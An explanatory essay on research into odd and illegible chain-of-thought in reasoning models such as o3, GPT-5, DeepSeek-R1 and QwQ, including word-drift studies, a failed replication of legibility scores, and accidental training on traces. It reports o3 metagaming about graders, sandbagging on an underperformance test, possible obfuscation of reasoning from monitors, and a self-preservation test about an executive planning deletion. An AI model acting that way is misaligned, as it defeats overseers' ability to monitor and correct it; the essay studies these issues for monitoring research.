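In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a paper on training models not to scheme (pursue a goal while hiding it from people), which includes many of o3's traces. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn reproduces several passages from it in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025). In one, a remark about tests turns into "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and the trace then repeats a few of these words more than ten times.

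Some of o3's uses of "overshadow" almost make sense. When it writes that one instruction "overshadows" another because developers outrank users, it evidently means "overrides". But in "we can elegantly pick overshadow to appear not incompetent", the word is used as a noun and has no obvious meaning.

The paper also compared the words in o3's traces with a 2017 collection of web text. According to 1a3orn, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in ordinary text. For "overshadow" the ratio reached about 60,000. Because these words are rare in ordinary text, even ratios this large can still mean low frequencies in the traces. If "marinade" appears once in ten million words of web text, for example, it appears less than once per thousand words in the traces.

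An average can also hide that a word appears mostly in one phrase. In a test of whether o3 would deliberately underperform, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". The model seems to be repeating a stock phrase rather than using "marinade" as a word with its own meaning.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who has read traces from many models, compared o3 with DeepSeek-R1 on the same chemistry question. DeepSeek-R1 writes of the compound, "Perhaps I misread the name." o3 writes "Let's vantage illusions parted" and later "Team musicals overshadow." This single example was chosen to make a point, but the word counts show that such language was also common in o3's traces on ordinary science questions.

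### Watchers, scoreboards and "Redwood"

Filler like this is easy to spot, but a change in what a word refers to can pass for normal English. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI looked for such changes in versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They were studying what they call metagaming, where the model reasons outside the task's scenario about how someone might grade or monitor its response. In one task, the model has to record values that exceed a required limit, and it speculates in its trace that a language model will score how believable the log is.

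Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through training in five test scenarios. o3 rarely used them early on, but later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. In a story about a football match, "scoreboard" would normally mean the one in the stadium, but in the later traces it could mean whatever was grading the model's response. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces by hand to find these terms, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out in a frequency count.

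Some of this is a change in topic as well as in meaning. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of traces that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the same training, although o3 wasn't training on those tests. A model that writes more about graders will use more words for graders. Longer traces don't explain the rise, since metagaming increased in the log task while the number of tokens stayed about the same. But to isolate the change in meaning, someone would have to compare the words o3 used for a grader early and late in training.

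"Redwood" is a clearer case. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and o3 used its name more often than "OpenAI" in the five scenarios. The name usually related to deception, evaluation or alignment, but it also appeared next to apparently imaginary tasks such as "Mine Safety". METR, which evaluates AI models, noted when testing GPT-5 that the model sometimes mistakenly attributed the evaluation to Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use the name for nearly anything related to AI safety. People similarly use some brand names for a whole type of product, but other speakers know about the change in meaning, whereas someone reading a trace for the first time would take "Redwood" literally.

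OpenAI reports that newer reinforcement learning runs also increased metagaming, so that result is not limited to one model. The analysis of word meanings covers only o3.

### Filler after safety training

Schoen has since said that repeated filler such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" is far rarer in o3 before safety training, and that the worst passages in the released model seem to be a direct result of that training. The published post doesn't contain this claim, and Schoen had not expected the finding. OpenAI's safety training for o3 included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so it trained their wording directly.

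OpenAI has released only a few full traces from before safety training, which makes the claim hard to check. The excerpts in the post do show that o3 used odd vocabulary before safety training, including "parted of conversation", "inspect vantage of conversation" and "(makes illusions)". Safety training may have made o3 use such phrases more often.

Safety training had uneven effects on metagaming. In the log task, the share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share in which the model misbehaved fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The share with metagaming fell only slightly in an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test of deliberate underperformance. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 stopped reasoning about graders in the log task or only stopped writing about them.

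This history appears to conflict with OpenAI's public commitment, mentioned in its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, not to apply "optimization pressure directly" to the traces of its frontier models. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means only rewards and penalties based on a trace's content, not fine-tuning on example traces. But fine-tuning on examples shapes wording at least as directly, so it would be wrong to conclude from the commitment that training did not affect the wording of o3's traces.

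### GPT-5 and its successors

GPT-5's traces resemble o3's. METR found what it calls "non-standard language" in GPT-5's traces, and found more when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, examining 81 traces from two versions of the model. In one trace, the model considers reusing existing solutions to programming problems and writes that some may be invalid because of "code illusions", which seems to mean code that only looks correct.

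Another excerpt comes from a test in which an executive who is about to delete the model is trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the model can cancel the emergency services. The model did not cancel them in any of ten runs. The excerpt includes "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops". The sentence leaves out small words, as private notes often do, but a reader who knows the scenario can follow it easily. It is much closer to ordinary English than "Team musicals overshadow".

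METR found limited evidence that such passages were less common than in GPT-5, but warned that its sample was too small for confident conclusions. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR's excerpts from GPT-5's traces include rows of dots, and a reader commenting on 1a3orn's essay noticed that nearly every row had exactly 16. According to its system card, the later GPT-5.3-Codex inserts far more non-Latin text than GPT-5 did. OpenAI nevertheless describes its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. This can be true of the terse passages, and even of many sentences with "illusions" in them, because a monitoring program only needs to recognise that the model is planning to cheat, not to understand every word.

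### Claude's readable traces

Nobody in these debates has shown a trace from Anthropic's Claude models with filler like o3's. Schoen, who has read many of o3's traces, describes Claude's as friendly, readable English. Claude keeps the small words that a model under pressure to be brief would drop, writing "The linter is complaining" instead of "linter complaining" (a linter is a program that checks code for errors). One reader of 1a3orn's essay suggested that Anthropic might show edited traces, which would make them a poor guide to what the model wrote.

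Anthropic has also trained on its models' traces, sometimes without intending to. The fullest account is Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which draws on Anthropic's own risk reports and system cards. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) It describes three cases in which whatever scored the model's behaviour could also see the trace:

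| Models | What happened | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this | No figure given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A second technical error, which went unnoticed for a long time | About 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes |

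Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random samples of the reward function's inputs would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random samples would miss all of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6.

The table doesn't show how much these errors changed Claude's wording. A reward function that can see a trace may ignore it or reward traces that look good. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the errors are not the main influence on the wording. He points out that Claude doesn't separate its trace strongly from its answer and sometimes does its thinking in the answer. Training that rewards a pleasant, readable answer could then carry over to the trace, even if no grader sees it.

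Greenblatt also guesses that Claude's traces reveal less of the model's reasoning than OpenAI's do. If so, Claude's traces are easier to read but less complete. o3 uses words like "illusions" and "vantage" in odd ways, but it will also write openly that it intends to get questions wrong. Published transcripts are much better evidence of how readable traces are than of how complete they are, because a reader can't see what a trace leaves out.

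### Six explanations for strange text

1a3orn's essay sets out six possible causes of strange traces, which can operate together, and suggests evidence that would tell them apart.

| Cause | How the strange text would arise | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | The odd words help the model reason more efficiently | Removing them hurts performance a lot |
| Spandrels | Useless habits spread because they accompanied good reasoning | Removing them changes little or nothing |
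| Context refresh | Filler breaks up a repetitive line of reasoning | The odd words come in long runs, and removing them hurts somewhat |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from readers | Odd words are more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | Wording wanders because nothing holds it to ordinary English | Penalising odd language costs nothing |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned procedures interfere with each other | Odd words appear mostly on unusual combinations of topics |

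1a3orn uses o3's word "watchers" as an example of how a new language might begin. The word appears in a trace about wanting "to appear plausible to watchers", where it means people who may be looking at the model's work. If hundreds of words shifted in meaning like this, a trace would be unreadable to outsiders but still useful to the model.

"Spandrel" is a term from evolutionary biology for a feature that arises as a by-product of something else. 1a3orn compares it to an athlete's habit of wearing red socks after winning in them. Reinforcement learning can similarly reward behavior that didn't help. If o3 solved a hard problem after repeating "marinade" ten times, training would reinforce the repetition along with the solution.

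As an example of context refresh, 1a3orn cites a trace in which o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returns to the question. The filler may have pushed the earlier reasoning far enough back for the model to try something else. It is equally possible that the model got stuck in a loop and escaped by chance.

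If o3 were deliberately obfuscating its reasoning, it might, for example, write "marinade" instead of "cheat" when it expected someone to read the trace. 1a3orn doubts this because "marinade" was less common on alignment tests, where it appeared at 6,943 times its rate in ordinary text, than on science questions. OpenAI also asked 13 reasoning models to follow instructions about their traces, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words, and they succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. A model that can't avoid a word when asked is unlikely to be using a private code. However, OpenAI acknowledges that following an instruction is only a proxy for hiding something on purpose.

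Natural drift would change a model's language without necessarily making it better suited to reasoning, much as the speech of people isolated on an island for four centuries would change. 1a3orn thinks drift can't be the whole explanation, because penalising odd language seems to reduce performance somewhat. The evidence for this is thin, though, since DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward on only one small model.

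The example of conflicting shards is a distracted person making breakfast who mixes up two familiar routines, putting the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. 1a3orn has no passage from o3 that clearly shows this kind of conflict, and the explanation predicts no large increase in odd language over training.

Several of these predictions depend on deleting the strange words and seeing whether the model gets worse. The results would be hard to interpret, because a model used to writing "disclaim" would be in an unfamiliar situation without it, much as QwQ-32B-Preview was when researchers blocked its English words. Accuracy could therefore fall somewhat whether the word is useful or just a habit. 1a3orn also thinks the causes may act in sequence, with a phrase starting as a spandrel, then helping the model get unstuck, and only later acquiring a meaning.

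### Whether meanings drift by default

In 2026, Schoen, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist argued publicly about which kind of trace is normal. Schoen holds that outcome-based reinforcement learning significantly changes the meanings of words unless something else in training acts on the trace. Schoen compares the result to quick phone notes in a shorthand that evolved over time and that nobody else could read. Schoen does not claim that models invent an alien language, or that they all end up repeating filler.

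Schoen's main evidence is o3 before safety training and DeepSeek's complaints about DeepSeek-R1-Zero's readability. Schoen also cites Meta's report on its code model CWM, according to which gibberish usually earns lower rewards and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later when some successful gibberish gets reinforced. Schoen argues that readable traces from Gemini or Grok don't count against this view because outsiders don't know what Google and xAI did to them. If a company's traces suddenly become polite and clear, Schoen first suspects that the company has trained on them.

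nostalgebraist thinks that o3 is the exception. On this account, the traces of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi all read much more like ordinary English than o3's, including o3's from before safety training. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist's explanation is that a model that starts reinforcement learning with readable traces tends to keep them.

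nostalgebraist also asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of its own favourite words, beginning "marinade parted illusions". The trace tried ciphers, letter counts and synonyms, then wrote out the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, ending with "(lol)". It never connected the puzzle with its own habit. Schoen replies that a model may be able to use words in its trace without being able to interpret them in a prompt. That is possible, but it is hard to see what fourteen copies of one phrase could be contributing, and Schoen agrees that the loops are probably useless.

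1a3orn puts more weight on the traces that a model learns from before reinforcement learning. If a developer fine-tunes each new model on its predecessor's traces, the new model will inherit any strangeness in them, which would explain why GPT-5 sounds like o3. OpenAI hasn't confirmed doing this. 1a3orn thinks o3's repetition comes from a flawed training setup and expects OpenAI to get rid of the repetition because it has no benefit.

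1a3orn tested whether terse traces are the start of a new language by reading DeepSeek-V3.2's traces on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. DeepSeek penalises length in training, and the traces lose verbs and spaces as they go on. The model's abbreviations often don't save tokens, as an efficient code should. For example, "Dg" is two tokens, while "Dog" is one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. In another trace, a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when typing Chinese phonetically. 1a3orn concludes that the model is imitating human shorthand.

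This is good evidence about where DeepSeek-V3.2's abbreviations come from, but weaker evidence against Schoen, who doesn't claim that drift makes language more efficient. A word like "scoreboard" can come to mean a grader without saving any tokens.

Each side accuses the other of having an explanation that could fit any result. nostalgebraist points out that Schoen treated DeepSeek-R1 as evidence of drift when its traces seemed unreadable, and as a model that DeepSeek had corrected when they seemed readable. nostalgebraist adds that in the one case where people know something about training on traces, o3's safety training, the traces became harder to read. Schoen objects that any result can also be explained by blaming each strange model on its own training fault. Both criticisms are fair, since both explanations rely heavily on training details that companies don't publish.

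The two sides also agree on some points. Schoen accepts that newer GPT-5 models write more ordinary English than o3, but sees this as a reason to suspect training on the trace. nostalgebraist accepts Meta's result as some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish. 1a3orn initially suspected that o3's strange passages were extremely rare and withdrew this after seeing the word counts, but still notes that other people choose which passages get published. 1a3orn also accepts that a model may give words like "watchers" a special meaning, but says that bored nine-year-olds can invent more new language than that in five minutes. Schoen thinks this understates how far the meanings shifted.

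Several of the disputed observations fit both positions. DeepSeek-R1 is readable, but DeepSeek designed its warm start to make it so. The GPT-5 models could have inherited their language from o3, or it could have drifted again. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic stopped directly rewarding the wording of traces from Claude 4.5 onwards but still started training with traces from earlier Claude models, and the new traces remained readable. Nostalgebraist would expect this from a good starting point. Schoen can answer that the earlier pressure survived in those starting traces, and that the later accidents and Claude's blurred line between trace and answer added more pressure.

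Schoen cites readability scores for open models, but nostalgebraist doubts those scores. The disagreement is partly about whether outside companies were running the models correctly.

A direct test of drift would start with a model whose traces are readable, train it at length with outcome-based reinforcement learning, and then check word meanings by hand, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did. o3 before safety training comes close, but outsiders don't know what its traces looked like at the start. Researchers have run controlled tests of drift on smaller models. 1a3orn doubts that anyone will again train a frontier model from plain text and reinforcement learning alone, because developers can start from the previous model's traces. If that is right, perhaps no frontier developer will run the default that Schoen describes.

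## Machine-graded readability and a result that did not replicate

The readability scores that Schoen cites and nostalgebraist doubts come from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025). Arun Jose had a language model grade traces from 14 models and concluded that reinforcement learning often makes traces hard to read. Others who repeated the experiment did not get the same result for DeepSeek-R1, and Jose has since withdrawn some of his claims.

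### How a model grades a trace

A researcher gives a language model (the grader or judge) a trace and written instructions, and the grader returns a score. Researchers can score thousands of traces this way, far more than they have time to read, but the scores depend heavily on the instructions. *CLORE* (2026), which aims to make reasoning more efficient, asks its graders what percentage of a response is illegible or irrelevant to the task, so a clear digression counts the same as gibberish.

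Jose's only grader was GPT-4o, which used a scale where 1 means fully readable and higher scores mean less readable. He took the questions from GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, and removed the answer choices to make them harder. He also split traces into pieces of about 5,000 characters and had each piece graded. On a chemistry question about a ring-shaped molecule, DeepSeek-R1 began in ordinary English and scored 1. A later piece that scored 5 contains "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", which a chemist could still follow. A piece that scored 8 includes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

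Jose classed ten of the models as reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Claude. All except the Claude models sometimes wrote an illegible trace followed by a readable answer. The mean score was 4.59 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 4.30 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base model as the two DeepSeek reasoning models, almost never produced illegible text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. Traces usually started out readable and became less so, and they were less readable on harder questions.

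### Whether QwQ needed the unreadable parts

Jose then tested whether the illegible text was useful. He cut QwQ's traces at the first piece that scored 6 or more, gave the model what was left and made it answer immediately. It gave 36% more incorrect answers.

A 36% increase in errors is easy to confuse with a 36% fall in accuracy, so anyone quoting the result should say which quantity changed. The effect on accuracy depends on the starting error rate. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, a 36% increase brings that to about 82, and its correct answers fall from 40 to about 18, a drop of more than half. If it starts with 40 wrong, its correct answers fall from 60 to about 46, a drop of about a quarter.

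The main objection is that cutting a trace removes everything after the cut, including the parts that make sense. A commenter on Jose's post gave the example of a model adding 43 + 29 + 86 + 12. It gets 72, writes "marinade marinade", and then goes on to 158 and 170. If the trace stops at the first "marinade", the model has to do the last two additions at once and will probably do worse, even though "marinade" contributed nothing. Jose repeated the test with pieces of 500 characters, which should remove less of the readable text, and got similar results. Smaller pieces don't fully answer the objection, because he still discarded everything after the cut.

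Unfamiliar text can also lower accuracy by itself, which may have happened when researchers blocked QwQ-32B-Preview's English words. Caleb Biddulph, whose idea of "vestigial" reasoning Jose draws on, describes a model whose performance fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual trace. He thinks the unfamiliar prompt simply confused it.

A better test would delete only the nonsensical words, fine-tune the model on the edited traces until it adapted to them, and measure its accuracy. The commenter was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for traces as illegible as o3's, partly because models have difficulty identifying which odd words matter. He had wanted to try something similar but never did.

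In his other test, Jose sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and checked whether the less legible ones were more or less likely to be correct. The average correlation was 0.061, which means that legibility accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others. Jose inferred that QwQ makes some use of illegible text but doesn't reason better with it. His data best support the conclusion that the illegible text is unlikely to be a secret, more efficient language.

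### The same model on a different server

DeepSeek-R1 is too large for most researchers to run themselves. Jose used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models, and his requests went to Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) reports having used DeepSeek-R1 a lot through OpenRouter and almost always finding its traces fluent, so the gibberish in Jose's paper looked like output from a badly configured server.

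To check, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three responses to each and GPT-4o as the grader, but used a different host, Novita. An earlier attempt had also used Microsoft's Azure, but Azure's responses often had no final answer, apparently because they reached the length limit. The table compares the Novita run with nostalgebraist's recalculation of Jose's published data.

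| DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, without answer choices | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scores of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. The three that scored 5 were readable, though GPT-4o criticized their convoluted chemical naming, repetition and unclear phrasing. Jose's paper reports that 29.4% of Targon traces scored 7 or more. nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the published data and got a different one, but both are far above Novita's zero.

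Targon and Novita apparently both served a compressed copy of the model, with its numbers rounded to 8 bits to save memory. Novita's copy gave better answers, so Targon's is more likely to have been faulty. Jose had earlier recalled that the hosts returning readable traces were the ones marked as serving a compressed copy, which might have meant that the readable traces came from a damaged model. DeepSeek no longer offers DeepSeek-R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host with the original.

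The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's traces averaged a score of 7 or more. Targon's answers to these were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it picks out the questions where Targon happened to do worst. A second run on Targon would probably also have done somewhat better on them. The overall error rates in the table don't have this problem.

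### How a server can produce nonsense

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that at each step 100,000 tokens would make no sense, and each has a probability of one in a billion. The server will pick one of them about once in 10,000 tokens, so a trace of 5,000 tokens will usually contain none. If a fault makes each of them ten times as likely, the same trace will contain about five. Each stray token also becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes further strange tokens more likely.

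A bug in the host's software, overly coarse rounding, or a high sampling temperature could cause this. Temperature controls how often the server picks less probable tokens, and Jose had noticed that a low temperature produced fewer illegible traces. nostalgebraist calls the result "token soup" and has seen it in final answers as well as in traces. It differs from o3's odd vocabulary, since o3 keeps reusing the same few words. The rerun doesn't show what was wrong with Targon's server.

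A fault of this kind would also explain why Jose's traces got worse as they went on, and why they were worse on harder questions, which tend to produce longer traces. It is less clear why the final answers stayed readable. They are much shorter, so less can go wrong, but their length doesn't adequately explain Jose's observation that the text suddenly becomes coherent again.

### What Jose conceded

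The rerun convinced Jose that faulty hosting had contaminated his results, and he accepted that some of his paper's claims lack good evidence. He wrote that he should have tested each host's copy of the model on a benchmark instead of trusting OpenRouter's labels, and that the work should have been a blog post about a subset of the results. He also published his code and data, which made the problem easier to find.

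Jose still defends the two QwQ tests as evidence that models get some use from illegible text. He thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of this. He also argues that the DeepSeek-R1 comparison doesn't show that illegible text is useless, since such text could help a model, but less than readable reasoning would have. nostalgebraist agrees and claims only that the gibberish didn't help compared with readable reasoning, but suspects that it didn't help at all. Jose thinks Schoen's position on drift holds up without his own paper, because Schoen now has better evidence from OpenAI's models.

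### When graders disagree

Bernick (2026), in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also reran Jose's code for DeepSeek-R1 on Novita and found no garbled text. GPT-4o gave Jose's old traces largely the same scores as before, so a change in the grader doesn't explain the difference. The worst new trace, which scored 5, is tedious, but a chemist could read all of it. It works through a four-step chemical synthesis, establishing which atoms connect to which fairly early and then going back and forth about their arrangement in space for most of its length.

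Bernick's new QwQ traces, by contrast, scored as high as Jose's, and possibly higher. But when several other models graded the same traces with the same instructions, they disagreed substantially with GPT-4o and with one another. A grader can therefore give consistent scores without measuring what the researcher intends.

Bernick looked for other things that might be raising GPT-4o's illegibility scores. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to score high. GPT-4o often mentioned the switching in its explanations. Bernick had GPT-4o-mini translate a random sample of the passages and judge whether they were coherent in context, and it found that almost all of them were. Traces with many phrases like "hmm" and "maybe I" also scored higher, although a model that is openly confused is still easy to follow. Repetition made no noticeable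 difference.

These results are correlations, and long traces on hard questions probably contain more Chinese, more hesitation and more nonsense. The check on the Chinese also relies on another language model. But its result fits with Li and colleagues' finding that QwQ's language switches mostly used ordinary words with their ordinary meanings. A score meant to warn about unmonitorable reasoning shouldn't count coherent Chinese as gibberish if the monitor can handle both languages.

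### Letting a weaker model finish the trace

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito) tests whether a much weaker model can use part of a trace to reach the right answer, rather than asking for an opinion about readability. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, GPQA and logic puzzles from the Law School Admission Test. They kept only problems that all 12 models had solved, so every trace led to a correct answer.

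The researchers gave the weaker model the problem and the first three sentences of the trace, let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens and checked its answer. They repeated this with the first six sentences, the first nine and so on. "Transfer utility" is the weaker model's average accuracy across these attempts. If a trace has 12 sentences and the model fails after three and six but succeeds after nine and twelve, the trace scores 0.5. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Without any of the trace, they solved only about a fifth of the mathematics problems.

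A trace that states the answer in its first sentence would get a high score without explaining anything. A second measure therefore records how evenly the weak model's first successes are spread across the trace, and is low if they are bunched at one point. Roytburg and colleagues also measured efficiency by length, the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, and the number of steps that a language model labelled as backtracking. The table ranks seven of the 12 models, with 1 for the shortest, least repetitive or most helpful traces.

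| Model | Accuracy | Length | Repetition | Backtracking | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The paper's abstract says that the best-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. This is true of gpt-oss-120b, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are also among the most accurate and rank first and third. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is only −0.39. Transfer utility correlates more strongly with trace length, at 0.68, since longer traces give a weak model more to work with. The ranking stays fairly similar after adjusting for length,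 so length isn't the whole explanation. It also stays similar when the researchers remove everything after the correct answer first appears in a trace.

Transfer utility measures how much of the work a trace spells out, not how human it sounds. gpt-oss-120b's traces are condensed, and a competent reader may get through them faster than through DeepSeek-R1's many rechecks, but they probably skip steps that a weak model needs. An expert thinking aloud would skip many of the same steps. The measure could also miss nonsense, since a stray word like "marinade" between two correct sums might not change a weak model's answer.

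Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces with high transfer utility are easier to check. They had weak models judge whether each trace was correct, using wrong traces from problems that most of the 12 models had failed. In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini flagged 81% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces but only 35% of gpt-oss-120b's. On GPQA, it flagged 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and 25% of gpt-oss-120b's. The paper attributes the GPQA result to the weak models' lack of knowledge, because a reader can redo a sum but can't work out a chemical fact from the text. The wrong traces come from different problems for different models, so some of the gap may arise because some models' errors were easier to spot. Even so, spelling out the steps of a trace doesn't seem to be enough when the reader lacks the knowledge to check them.

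This method needs no judgment about style, and different weak models rank the 12 models in nearly the same order. It does not directly measure readability for people, whose ratings are separate evidence. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) adapts the idea to test for drift by having readers guess the final answer from a truncated trace without seeing the problem.

### Which findings about open models survive

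The finding that DeepSeek-R1 often writes gibberish on GPQA did not replicate. Two people repeated the experiment on another host with the same grader and found the traces readable.

No one has confirmed or refuted Jose's score for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because no host now offers the model and running it privately is expensive. The best evidence that its traces were hard to read is still DeepSeek's own report, which doesn't depend on Jose's hosts. nostalgebraist points out that Jose's scores for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 were close, which would suggest that DeepSeek's efforts to make DeepSeek-R1 readable achieved little. This doesn't follow if the DeepSeek-R1 score is wrong.

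QwQ's high scores do replicate, but they partly reflect Chinese text and hesitation, and how much reflects real nonsense is unknown. The near-zero correlation with correctness probably holds too, since it comes from comparing many responses by the same model to the same question. In a related test, Bernick gave QwQ complete traces and had it answer from them. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the advantage disappeared after adjusting for length.

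Reinforcement learning can still produce nonsense in open models. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) trained models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and found that several setups, especially those with a high sampling temperature, produced high accuracy along with nonsensical tokens. These results come from particular training settings and don't show how often released models write this way.

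### A checklist for legibility scores

- **Who ran the model?** A study of an open model should name the host and sampling settings, and show that the model reaches its usual accuracy there. A host that makes a model worse at the task may also make its traces worse.
- **What counts as illegible?** The instructions should separate nonsense from foreign languages, hesitation, repetition and irrelevance. A single score that combines them can rise for any of these reasons.
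- **Do different graders agree?** Averaging helps with bias, and *CLORE* averages graders from three companies, but the separate scores show whether they are measuring the same thing.
- **Does the score describe the whole trace or its worst part?** If nine pieces of a trace score 1 and the tenth scores 8, the average is only 1.7, although a monitor would have trouble with the tenth.
- **Did the comparison account for length?** Longer traces have more room for strange tokens, language switches and hesitation, and they come disproportionately from harder questions.
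- **Can outsiders read the traces?** The explanation attached to a score of 5 can sound alarming until someone looks at the text. Readers should check a random sample as well as the worst cases.
- **Is the score standing in for something else?** Even a reliable legibility score doesn't show which steps produced the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that capable language models could identify the important steps in a trace better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. Training a model specifically for the task helped a lot with incorrect responses, but it remained far from that limit on correct ones.

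## The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers compare a trained model with the base model it started from to find out whether reinforcement learning gave the model a new habit or made an existing one more common, which legibility scores can't show. If the base model occasionally checks its work and the trained model does so on nearly every problem, training has made a behaviour from the pretraining text more common. If the base model never checks its work, training may have added the behaviour. It is hard to establish that the base model never does so, though, and much of the disagreement depends on how many attempts it gets.

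### Reflection in base models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, gave 500 competition mathematics problems to base models from several developers. They sampled eight responses to each problem at each of ten temperatures, or 40,000 responses per model, and counted phrases that suggest the model is reconsidering. They left out "wait" because it doesn't reliably indicate reflection.

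Qwen2.5 models used phrases such as "recheck" and "try again" the most. DeepSeek-Math-7B and Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B also used some, but Llama-3.1-8B used none. A follow-up by the same group, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), also reports "aha moments" in DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from that model, so reinforcement learning probably didn't create its habit of interrupting itself.

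Much of this early reflection was useless. Liu and colleagues found that in some responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model confirmed a correct answer or fixed a wrong one. In others, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, or kept reconsidering without reaching an answer. In a smaller Qwen model, most of the reflective phrases were in responses that were wrong, perhaps because the model reconsiders more often on problems it can't solve.

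Reinforcement learning doesn't remove all the harmful reflection. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, often saw Qwen2.5-32B reach a correct intermediate answer during training and then abandon it after further reasoning. They call this an "Oops moment".

### Why responses get shorter before they get longer

In several of the small replications of DeepSeek's training, response length fell at first and then rose sharply. To find out why, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle like the make-24 game but with a varying target. The reward was 0 for a response with no readable answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong answer and 1 for a correct one.

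GRPO's scaling makes the 0.1 format reward matter a lot early in training. Suppose three of eight responses have a readable wrong answer and the other five have no readable answer. The mean reward is 0.0375 and the standard deviation is 0.048, so every token in the readable responses gets a weight of +1.29 and every token in the others gets −0.77. The weights would be the same if the format reward were 1. Responses that ramble until they hit the length limit get the negative weight, so the average length falls.

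After about step 88, the model began to gain more from correct answers than from readable ones. It tried more combinations of numbers, which made its correct responses longer, and it also wrote more useless reflection.

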